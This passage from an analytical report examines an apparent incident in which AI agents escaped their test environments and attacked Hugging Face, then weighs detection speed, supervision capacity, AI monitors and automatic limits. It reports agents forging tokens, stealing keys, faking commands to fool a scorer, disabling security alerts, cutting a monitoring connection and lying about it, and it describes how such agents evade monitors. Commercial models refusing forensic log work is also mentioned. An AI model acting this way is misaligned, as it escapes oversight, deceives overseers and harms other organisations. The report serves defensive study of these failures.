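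11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. It cut off the agents' network access on 13 July, about 58 hours after they first got internal data from its server.

The attack had already shrunk by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because no agent had mentioned that many were about to run out of budget. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack yet, so the shutdown was probably not a response to it. Luck may be why Hugging Face faced a much smaller attack on 13 July.

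Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found its own role by investigating a different attack. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were still breaking into more machines. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took full control of a server.

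On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face keys among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys and learned that it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. This was how OpenAI discovered that the two incidents were one, according to an OpenAI talk recounted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

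By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models involved. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and stopped one last version. It took this long even though OpenAI controlled all the machines.

The published start dates differ, mostly because they refer to different events. OpenAI dates the incident from 8 July, when agents first reached the internet again. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 on 9 July, with the earliest action in the logs the company recovered. Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July for the restart of the tests, but the agents' records begin on the evening of 7 July. Willison dates OpenAI's first call to Hugging Face to 16 July, but OpenAI's later, more detailed report dates it to 17 July.

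### Why the warnings didn't lead to a stop

OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the people who saw it either didn't recognise what it meant or didn't get the information to someone who would have stopped the tests.

OpenAI's new rules address both problems. They set out which behaviour staff must report to more senior people, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to continue the 27 June tests, which went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop them.

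Responders also had to infer what the agents were doing from network traffic, although the agents described it openly in their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. When one agent found the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, not of agents in research tests. An automatic monitor could have found plenty of evidence of unauthorised communication in these agents' reasoning.

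The records of the agents' actions were less trustworthy. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained faked commands, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases they found were small tests, and the faked commands were aimed at the test's automatic scorer, not at people. But the same trick could slow a human investigation, especially if agents used it more widely.

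Another cause of delay was that neither company had all the information. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but didn't know they had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose agents they were, and said in its announcement that it couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a commercial or an open-weight model. The companies connected the agents to the break-in only because OpenAI happened to ask about the stolen keys.

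### Reading the logs

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. A person reading each one for ten seconds would need nearly 49 hours, not counting time to interpret them. The agents took 7,677 of these actions on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

Hugging Face said that while fighting off the intrusion, it retrieved some of these records from an outside server that the agents had used as a base (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Without them, the company would have known much less about what the agents had done.

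Hugging Face's staff used AI models to read the logs, sort real damage from decoys, and list the keys that the agents had touched. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs were full of attack code and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack, since choosing and installing one during an attack would waste time.

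The agents had also encoded much of their data. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' encryption key. A team that ran only the simple search could have cancelled the secrets it found and thought it had finished, while the other three quarters still worked.

The outside investigators had even more to read. The message board had about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, and there were around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days. Their AI assistants wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time.

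The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. Responders who rely on AI to read logs during an attack would have less time to check its output than Wijk and colleagues had.

Nearly all of this reading happened after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. The reading shows that AI can help people understand an attack much sooner, but people can sometimes stop an attack before they fully understand it. Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing who ran them, and OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June without reading every message.

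### Faster alerts after July

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training runs and tests of its leading models. It tested the new system by replaying the records of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

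Those 30 minutes don't seem to be counted from the first outside access. An alert a little over 30 hours before the breach would have come on 9 or 10 July, but agents had already opened a public website just after midnight on 8 July. The replay was also an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with the July attack in mind.

Better evidence comes from an actual incident in September, when an agent got past restrictions on internet access during a training run. OpenAI's system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September and reports that OpenAI stopped the run.

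By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models when they had access to tools. Deciding on such an expensive pause took days longer than reviewing a single alert. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

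Eighteen minutes is much shorter than the weeks it took before, but the figure comes from one company's own account of one incident. Responding that quickly also depends on the alerts staying on. In October, OpenAI reported that an agent working on a repair had turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages during a search, and it applied this instruction to the alerts. Another agent removed a program's connection to the monitoring system while moving the program, then told the user it hadn't. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says OpenAI doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour.

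Neither agent seems to have been hiding an attack, but a fleet that turned off its own alerts by mistake would gain as much time as one that did so deliberately.

Most other incidents are harder to compare because the public knows little about when they began or when anyone noticed. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026) relays a Fortune report of more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading AI companies left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. It adds that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and that other AI models do much of the monitoring. Staff may see scores go up without seeing how the agents achieved them.

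The table covers the incidents with at least one known date. It lists the July attack twice, because the two companies noticed it at different times.

| Incident | Start | First notice by staff | Stop | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 July | By 5 August |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 27 June for the network scan, 5 July for the takeover | 5 July | By 5 August |
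| Attack on Hugging Face, noticed by Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Between 11 and 13 July | 13 July | 16 July |
| The same attack, noticed by OpenAI | 8 July, first outside access | 20 July | 13 July, by Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | 9 July | 19 July | From 19 July | By 5 August |
| Agent reached the internet during training | 20 September | Within about 18 minutes | Unknown | By 25 September |
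| Agent turned off security alerts | 3 October | Unknown | Unknown | After 3 October |
| Agent removed a monitoring connection | Unknown | 6 October | Unknown | 6 October or later |

OpenAI's delays in June and July would have been far too long to stop agents that copied themselves onto outside machines. According to the window formula, if a single copy had begun doubling every 53 minutes when the agents first reached the internet on 8 July, a team that could remove 500 copies an hour would have lost control by about eight that morning. OpenAI recognised its own role twelve days later.

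But these agents were still a fleet, so OpenAI could have stopped them on 27 June, 5 July or 19 July. The delay gave the agents time to do more damage, some of it to another company, and to leave behind code and key material. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

### Noticing agents that no operator is watching

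OpenAI eventually found the agents in its own records. An uncontrolled population of agents has no operator to keep such records, so the first person to notice might be the owner of a hijacked machine or someone at a company whose service the agents use.

Hugging Face's experience in July gives some idea of what an outsider can see. Its staff could tell that the attacker was a system of AI agents because it carried out many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived machines, but they couldn't tell which model it used. They also seem to have had little idea how many agents there were. The summary of their technical timeline, which Schneier quotes, refers to "the agent" throughout, whereas the investigators with access to OpenAI's records counted about 700.

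Counting the agents would matter more if their population were growing. Outside observers would need at least two reliable counts to estimate its doubling time, and without that estimate they wouldn't know whether they had hours or weeks to stop it. But one agent working fast and ten working slowly could leave similar traces in a victim's logs.

The agents' communications were also easy to overlook. They passed commands and stolen data through text-sharing sites, services for testing web requests, and public datasets on Hugging Face itself. noze points out that these sites have excellent reputations, so traffic to them doesn't trigger alarms for suspicious addresses. The blocks of unused addresses that helped researchers measure Code Red would probably have revealed little, because the agents connected directly to existing services.

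The companies that run those public services may be better placed to notice the agents. In July, the agents' control program checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds from every machine it ran on. A company could look for such regular traffic, or for large numbers of encoded files that only automated programs open. Plenty of harmless software behaves the same way, so someone would have to investigate before blocking anything.

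Defenders could also leave fake access keys where agents are likely to look. The July agents found 14 working keys in one public dataset and another in an archive of leaked posts. A fake key in either place could have raised an alarm the first time an agent tried it, possibly before the agents had broken into anything. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires inside its research systems. On the open internet, human thieves would set off such alarms too, so an alarm alone wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had taken the key.

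Even after noticing a population of agents, outsiders might struggle to find out where it came from. When OpenAI called in July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI also recognised. These clues confirmed the source because OpenAI could check them. If the agents were running on hijacked machines, the same kind of clue would lead investigators to another victim.

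Nobody knows how well these methods would work against an uncontrolled population of agents. The agents in July were fairly conspicuous, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. They also attacked a company with a security team and its own AI tools. Someone whose television box slows down has much less reason to investigate and would probably restart it.

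## How many agents people can supervise, and how fast they decide

A company that runs its own agents can see much more of what they are doing than the owner of a hijacked television box can see of what the box is doing, but people have to watch them. More agents require more people, and research on robots can be used to roughly calculate how many people are needed.

### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. The neglect time, NT, is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention. The interaction time, IT, is how long a person then needs to understand its situation and give it new instructions. One robot therefore takes up a share IT / (IT + NT) of a person's time, and the number of robots that fill all of it is

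fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes two minutes. One person can then handle 16 agents, and 30,000 agents would need 1,875 people at once. Supervising them around the clock would take about 7,900 people working 40-hour weeks. These times are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If each check took five minutes, one person could handle seven agents, and 30,000 agents would need nearly 4,300 people at once.

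Fleets of that size already exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform alone. By the same calculation, the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem would need 625 supervisors.

Individual researchers also run more agents than they used to. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four at once, and more than 10% had run at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The heaviest users have reached the fan-out in the example, but nobody has reported whether they check each agent every half hour.

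*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. If each person supervised 16 agents, 100 million agents would require more than six million people supervising at once.

The formula probably makes supervision look easier than it is. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because the person has to choose which one to help and then work out what it has been doing. They think working out what the robot has been doing probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the formula assumes ideal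 conditions and ignores false alarms.

Neglect time measures how long an agent can work productively without attention, but a productive agent can still be breaking the rules. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example stops and waits when it hits an obstacle, whereas OpenAI's agents responded to obstacles in July by attacking another company. Safety depends on how long an agent needs to do something its supervisor can't undo, which may be much shorter than its neglect time.

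People are leaving agents alone for longer. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code, its programming tool, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If agents could safely be left alone for 45 minutes, one person could supervise 23 of them with two-minute checks. But Anthropic measured only how long the agents kept working, not whether it was safe to leave them alone.

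The calculation no longer holds if agents copy themselves without authorisation. If a supervisor has time to check 16 agents and their number doubles every 53 minutes, she will have 32 within an hour. She will then have time to check only half of them, assuming she knows the new ones exist.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each of an agent's actions in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. Only approval guarantees that someone looks at a harmful action before it takes effect, but it is the first of the three to become impractical.

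Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 370 a second. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, about 3,700 people would have to be approving decisions at all times. The agents would also spend much of their time waiting.

Users of coding agents often stop approving each action long before that. As they gain experience with Claude Code, they let it act without approval more often but also interrupt it more, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. This could be sensible, since a user who knows where agents go wrong may supervise them better by interrupting at the right moment than by approving every action.

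Even a person who approves every action may not check them carefully. In a 1999 study by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

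Watching takes less effort per action, but people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial and spot its occasional double steps. They missed about 15% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

Reliable machines are also harder to supervise. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated plane and managed its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. They noticed about four fifths of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant. They did much better when monitoring the engines was their only task. Someone who supervises 16 agents is closer to the busy volunteers, and has little reason to stay alert if the agents rarely misbehave.

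The direction of the effect probably applies to engineers supervising AI agents, but the percentages don't, because these experiments used students and volunteers on short simulations.

Agents' speed also makes them harder to supervise. A billion decisions a month across 30,000 agents is roughly one per agent every 80 seconds. An agent left alone for half an hour would make about 22 decisions, and a supervisor with two minutes to check them would have about five seconds for each.

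Reviewing afterwards removes the time pressure and lets reviewers choose how many records to read. But the action has already happened, and a self-replicating agent may have copied itself several times before anyone opens its record. Reviewers can also take a result at face value. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that agents' apparently finished research can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, and these agents weren't necessarily trying to hide anything.

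### From the alert to the decision

An alert from a monitoring tool usually goes to an on-call analyst, who may know a lot about attacks but nothing about the experiment that triggered it. The analyst has to find the team running the agent and ask whether its behavior was intended. To stop the agent against the team's wishes, the analyst needs someone with the authority to overrule the team. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to the right test within about a day, then advised that the test could continue.

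Suppose the analyst takes 10 minutes to see an alert and 20 to investigate it, the team takes 30 to answer her, and a manager takes another 30 to decide. That total of 90 minutes is quick for an office, but agents that doubled every 53 minutes would have more than tripled by then. If the alert came at night and people took an extra hour to wake up and log in, there would be seven times as many agents as when it arrived.

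Human intruders already move at about this pace. CrowdStrike reported that criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to reach a second machine, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has an interest in making attackers sound fast, but its average falls within the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues measured for a copy.

Analysts ask for confirmation because most alerts are not emergencies. Vectra AI, another vendor, surveyed 2,000 security analysts in 2023 and found that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them. A fleet of AI agents could trigger a similar number. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in 10,000 decisions by Anthropic's agents, it would raise over 3,000 false alarms a day.

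Olsen and Goodrich use the example of a security guard to describe the same problem. If the guard's screen shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder can get past while it is showing other cameras. If it shows whichever camera detects the most movement, it will show waving trees during a windstorm.

People also hesitate to stop agents because of the cost. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. The Russian report puts the agents' working time at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, so an hour of one agent's work costs very roughly $50.

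At that price, stopping 10,000 agents for an hour means giving up about half a million dollars' worth of work. That is a small price for stopping an outbreak, but if only one alarm in a hundred is real, a company that stops for every alarm gives up $50 million of work per real incident. A manager can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence before stopping everything, even though the agents may be multiplying while she waits. Stopping only the suspicious agents would cost far less, if the analyst can tell which ones they are.

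Nights and weekends may matter less for ordinary businesses than for AI developers. Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, found that Sundays accounted for 6.3% of its customers' weekly AI use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025. If use were spread evenly over the week, each day would account for 14.3%. Ramp's economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work during working hours, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

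That is one vendor's data about its own customers, and we can infer little from it about developers' tests, which can run through the weekend, as OpenAI's did in July.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

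| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
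| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |

The team in the earlier example, which could remove 500 copies an hour, had about eight hours to stop agents that doubled every 53 minutes. Even a report within 24 hours would reach the authorities far too late. If the agents doubled once a day, the team would have about 14 days. A developer that took ten days to notice the agents and then used all of New York's 72 hours to report them would leave the team about one day. If the developer instead used all of California's 15 days, its report would arrive about 11 days after the team's time had run out.

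The deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so a developer that notices neither has no deadline. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after recognising it, about as fast as the strictest of these rules would require. By then, Hugging Face had shut the agents out more than a week earlier.

Some replication might not require a report. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Agents that openly copied themselves onto a thousand servers without hurting anyone might fall outside both definitions.

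The deadlines are still useful because their purpose is to help authorities investigate incidents and other developers learn from them. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the reports it receives. The EU code asks for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident. SB 53's 24-hour rule comes closest to live response because that report goes to an authority that can act on the danger, such as the police, although the police can't cancel an API key or repair ten thousand servers.

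### Letting AI monitors read the rest

People who think supervision can scale want humans to set the rules and check a sample of the agents' decisions, while AI monitors read the rest. The monitors can work at night, and their number can grow as fast as the number of agents.

According to Mint, a monitor at Anthropic already checks every action by agents on the platform before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August, it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach people.

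Fifty cases a week is a comfortable workload but a tiny part of the total. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. The system must therefore read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one to two million.

That may be enough if the monitors pick the right 50. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic measures its supervision by coverage (the share of activity the monitors see), latency (how quickly they react) and escalation rate (how often they pass a case on). None of these measures how much the monitors miss. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents behave very well or that the monitors let too much through. To find out, a company could plant known violations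 among the agents' actions and count how many its monitors catch.

People who read a random sample of transcripts can catch some of what the monitors miss, but this works best on misbehaviour that is already common. About 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July attack. Someone who read the transcripts of five of the 1,200 agents at random would have had about a 99% chance of picking at least one attacker. If only 12 agents had been attacking, the chance would have been about 5%. A reviewer would have to read about 30,000 transcripts to be 95% sure of finding something that only one agent in 10,000 does.

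Random checks are therefore likely to miss the first copies in a growing population and find the problem once it has spread. The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. OpenAI staff saw the agents' first message board in May, and it stayed in use until July.

AI monitors have weaknesses of their own. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems they do. A single action can look harmless even when a hundred agents are working towards something harmful, although Anthropic says its system also looks for behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. A monitor also sees only what is connected to it, and an agent can cut that connection, as one of OpenAI's agents did.

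It wouldn't be fair to compare monitors with a perfect human supervisor, though, because no company could employ enough of those.

### What people still decide

Anthropic found that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. OpenAI describes a similar division in its own research, where people set priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model.

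People therefore control a large fleet mostly through the rules they set before the agents start, such as which systems the agents may use, how many may run at once, and what a monitor must block. They can still shut the whole fleet down, but they depend on monitors to alert them when they need to. If agents copy themselves onto hijacked servers, people can no longer shut them all down.

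## Limits and stops that act before a person decides

An automatic limit is a rule that software enforces without waiting for a person. For example, the software that launches agents might start no more than 100 an hour, however many the agents request. The operator sets the limit in advance, so it works equally well at any hour. But a limit strict enough to stop unauthorised agents can also interrupt useful work, which gives operators a reason to loosen it.

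### Six limits for a fleet

| Limit | Trigger | Effect | Speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on new agents | A request to start an agent beyond the cap | The request waits or fails | Immediate | Agents recruit others that are already running |
| Budget | An agent spends its allowance of money or tokens | The agent stops | Minutes to days, depending on the allowance | The allowance is too generous, or agents use someone else's account |
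| Expiring credentials | Time runs out without a renewal | The agent loses access | The lifetime of the credential | Agents renew the credentials or obtain longer-lasting ones |
| Slower outgoing connections | Many new addresses or a lot of data | Connections wait in a queue | Seconds or less | Agents send little, or use familiar services |
| Isolation of one group | An alarm about that group | The group loses contact with everything else | Seconds after the alarm | A shared service leaves a route open |
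| Fleet-wide stop | A severe alarm, or nobody answering one | All agents stop and no new ones start | Minutes, if the operator knows where every agent runs | The stop misses some agents, or people hesitate to use it |

All six depend on systems that the operator controls. If an agent runs on a hijacked server with its own copy of the weights, the operator can't end its process or withhold its budget. Expiring credentials still help if the agent relies instead on the operator's model.

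Crawley and Tanaka count expired credentials among the ways a population loses agents. The faster the agents multiply, the shorter the credentials' lifetime has to be to stop the population from growing. If the population doubles every 53 minutes, each agent starts another about every 76 minutes on average. If credentials lasted an hour and agents couldn't renew them, each agent would start fewer than one successor on average, and the population would die out. With four-hour credentials, each would start about three.

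OpenAI's agents got around this kind of limit twice in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, they sent a forged administrator token to the renewal function of their package server, and a flaw in the function made it return a valid one. On 9 July, they obtained year-long access tokens from the rebuilt server, according to OpenAI.

The package server also broke the agents' isolation. Their test environments had no direct internet access, but all of them could reach the server, which could reach the internet.

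OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message board the longer they could reason, so a tighter limit on reasoning might have kept some of them off it. The 22% of the test that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, to measure the most the agents could do.

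### How a cap changes the growth curve

Without a limit, new agents appear at the rate rN given earlier. If the operator's software starts at most g agents an hour, the growth equation becomes

dN/dt = the smaller of rN and g

The population grows exponentially until it reaches g/r agents. From that time, t₁, it grows in a straight line:

N(t) = g/r + g × (t − t₁)

Suppose the number of unauthorised agents starts at one and doubles every 53 minutes, and a cap limits new agents to 100 an hour. The cap starts to slow growth after about 6.2 hours, when there are 127 agents. They would reach 10,000 after 11.7 hours without the cap and about 105 hours with it, a delay of nearly four days.

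The cap can also let responders regain control after a late start. In the earlier example, a team that could remove 500 copies an hour lost control of such a population after about eight hours. If an operator's staff worked at the same rate, stopping agents one by one to spare the legitimate ones, the cap would ensure that they could always remove agents faster than new ones started. Even if they noticed only after ten days, they would face about 23,500 agents and could clear them in two and a half days.

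The cap has to apply to the whole fleet. If a rule only limits each agent to starting two others, the number of new agents can still double in every generation.

Legitimate agents also use part of the cap. If they normally need 80 starts an hour, a cap of 100 leaves only 20 for unauthorised ones. Once unauthorised agents multiply, requests pile up and ordinary jobs have to wait. That delay is a sign that something is wrong, and software can measure it.

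A cap on starts would have done little about the July attack, because the 700 agents that joined it were already running.

### The virus throttle

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard tested a limit of this kind on computer worms. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy machine contacts new ones less often and tends to return to those it has used recently. He proposed limiting only the rate of connections to new machines.

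*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version of the idea. The throttle keeps a list of up to five addresses that the machine contacted recently and lets connections to them through immediately. When the list is full, a connection to any other address joins a queue, and the throttle releases one address from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100 attempts, the throttle blocks all further connections.

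The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that tried 20 addresses a second, and it let five connections through. A version for the kind of traffic Slammer used stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds.

The researchers then released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. With no throttles, it infected all 16 in a little over 20 minutes. Throttles on half the machines barely changed that time. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached only about half the machines in 20 minutes and still hadn't reached them all after 70. When every machine had a throttle, the worm didn't spread.

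The throttle hardly disrupted normal use. Twycross and Williamson ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network through a simulated throttle, which flagged none of it as a worm. Occasional mistakes would have mattered little, because the throttle's first response is a short delay. The researchers thought avoiding disruption was essential, since users would soon uninstall a throttle that slowed their email. These results were preliminary, and computers today contact many more addresses than they did in 2003.

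An AI agent could easily stay below the throttle's limit. The University of Toronto worm made hundreds of model calls for each target, so it didn't need to contact a new machine every second. The July agents' control program checked the same public dataset every five seconds, and a throttle would have treated the dataset's address as familiar.

Limiting how fast a server can send data works better against agents. If a server can send only 10 megabits per second to unfamiliar addresses, sending the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes about 26 hours, compared with 16 minutes at a gigabit per second. This doesn't help against agents that copy only their text files or download public weights directly to the new machine.

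### Pauses in financial markets

Stock and futures exchanges also deal with software that acts faster than people, and they have more experience with automatic stops than AI companies do. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss the same day (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). During the fall, one fund manager's program sold about $1.9 billion worth of E-Mini futures (contracts that follow the S&P 500 index) in 13 minutes, while other sellers also outnumbered buyers.

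At 2:45:28 p.m., the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buyers became more interested during the pause, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough (IFM, 2011).

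The pause worked without switching off the program that had been selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program carried on until 2:51, into a rising market. The pause gave other traders a moment to react. The official report, quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), concluded that a pause gives time for people to reassess and "for algorithms to reset their parameters".

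But the pause covered only futures. FOW reports that a second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time. According to Benzinga's *SEC Report*, the existing market-wide halts were not triggered because prices hadn't fallen far enough. Regulators and exchanges soon added halts for single shares. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) describes a trial rule that stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. About 30 of these shares had fallen that far on 6 May.

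US exchanges have since replaced that rule with price bands that move with each share's recent price. If trading in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. If the fall reaches 20%, the market closes for the day.

It is hard to prove that halts calm markets. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, said its controls had "operated as designed". An advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. In March 2020, the market hit the 7% limit on four days and never reached 13%, but halts happen only after extreme falls, and prices sometimes recover from those without help.

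Critics argue that an approaching halt can speed up selling, because traders who fear getting stuck sell while they still can. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China, which introduced a trading halt at 5% and an early close at 7% in January 2016. On 7 January, the market fell to the second limit within minutes of reopening from the first halt, and trading ended for the day half an hour after it had begun. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening. China's markets had other troubles that week, so the halts may have been only part of the cause of the fall.

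Agents might similarly start helpers they don't yet need if they know that the fleet is close to a fixed maximum. A cap on starts per hour gives them less reason to rush, because a request that fails now can succeed later.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had no automatic stop in the system that failed on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013) describes the failure. A technician had copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders Knight had already filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

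Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed the $2 million limit in about a second.

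Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the system was still trading, then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This started the old code on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

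A rule already required such limits. Since 2011, brokers have had to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, or that look like mistakes or duplicates, before the orders reach an exchange. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided they complied. When it announced a $12 million settlement, the SEC (2013) said Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, instead of asking what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

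An operator of AI agents could make the same mistake. A dashboard that turns red at 1,000 agents doesn't limit anything unless the software that starts agents also stops at 1,000.

### What false alarms cost

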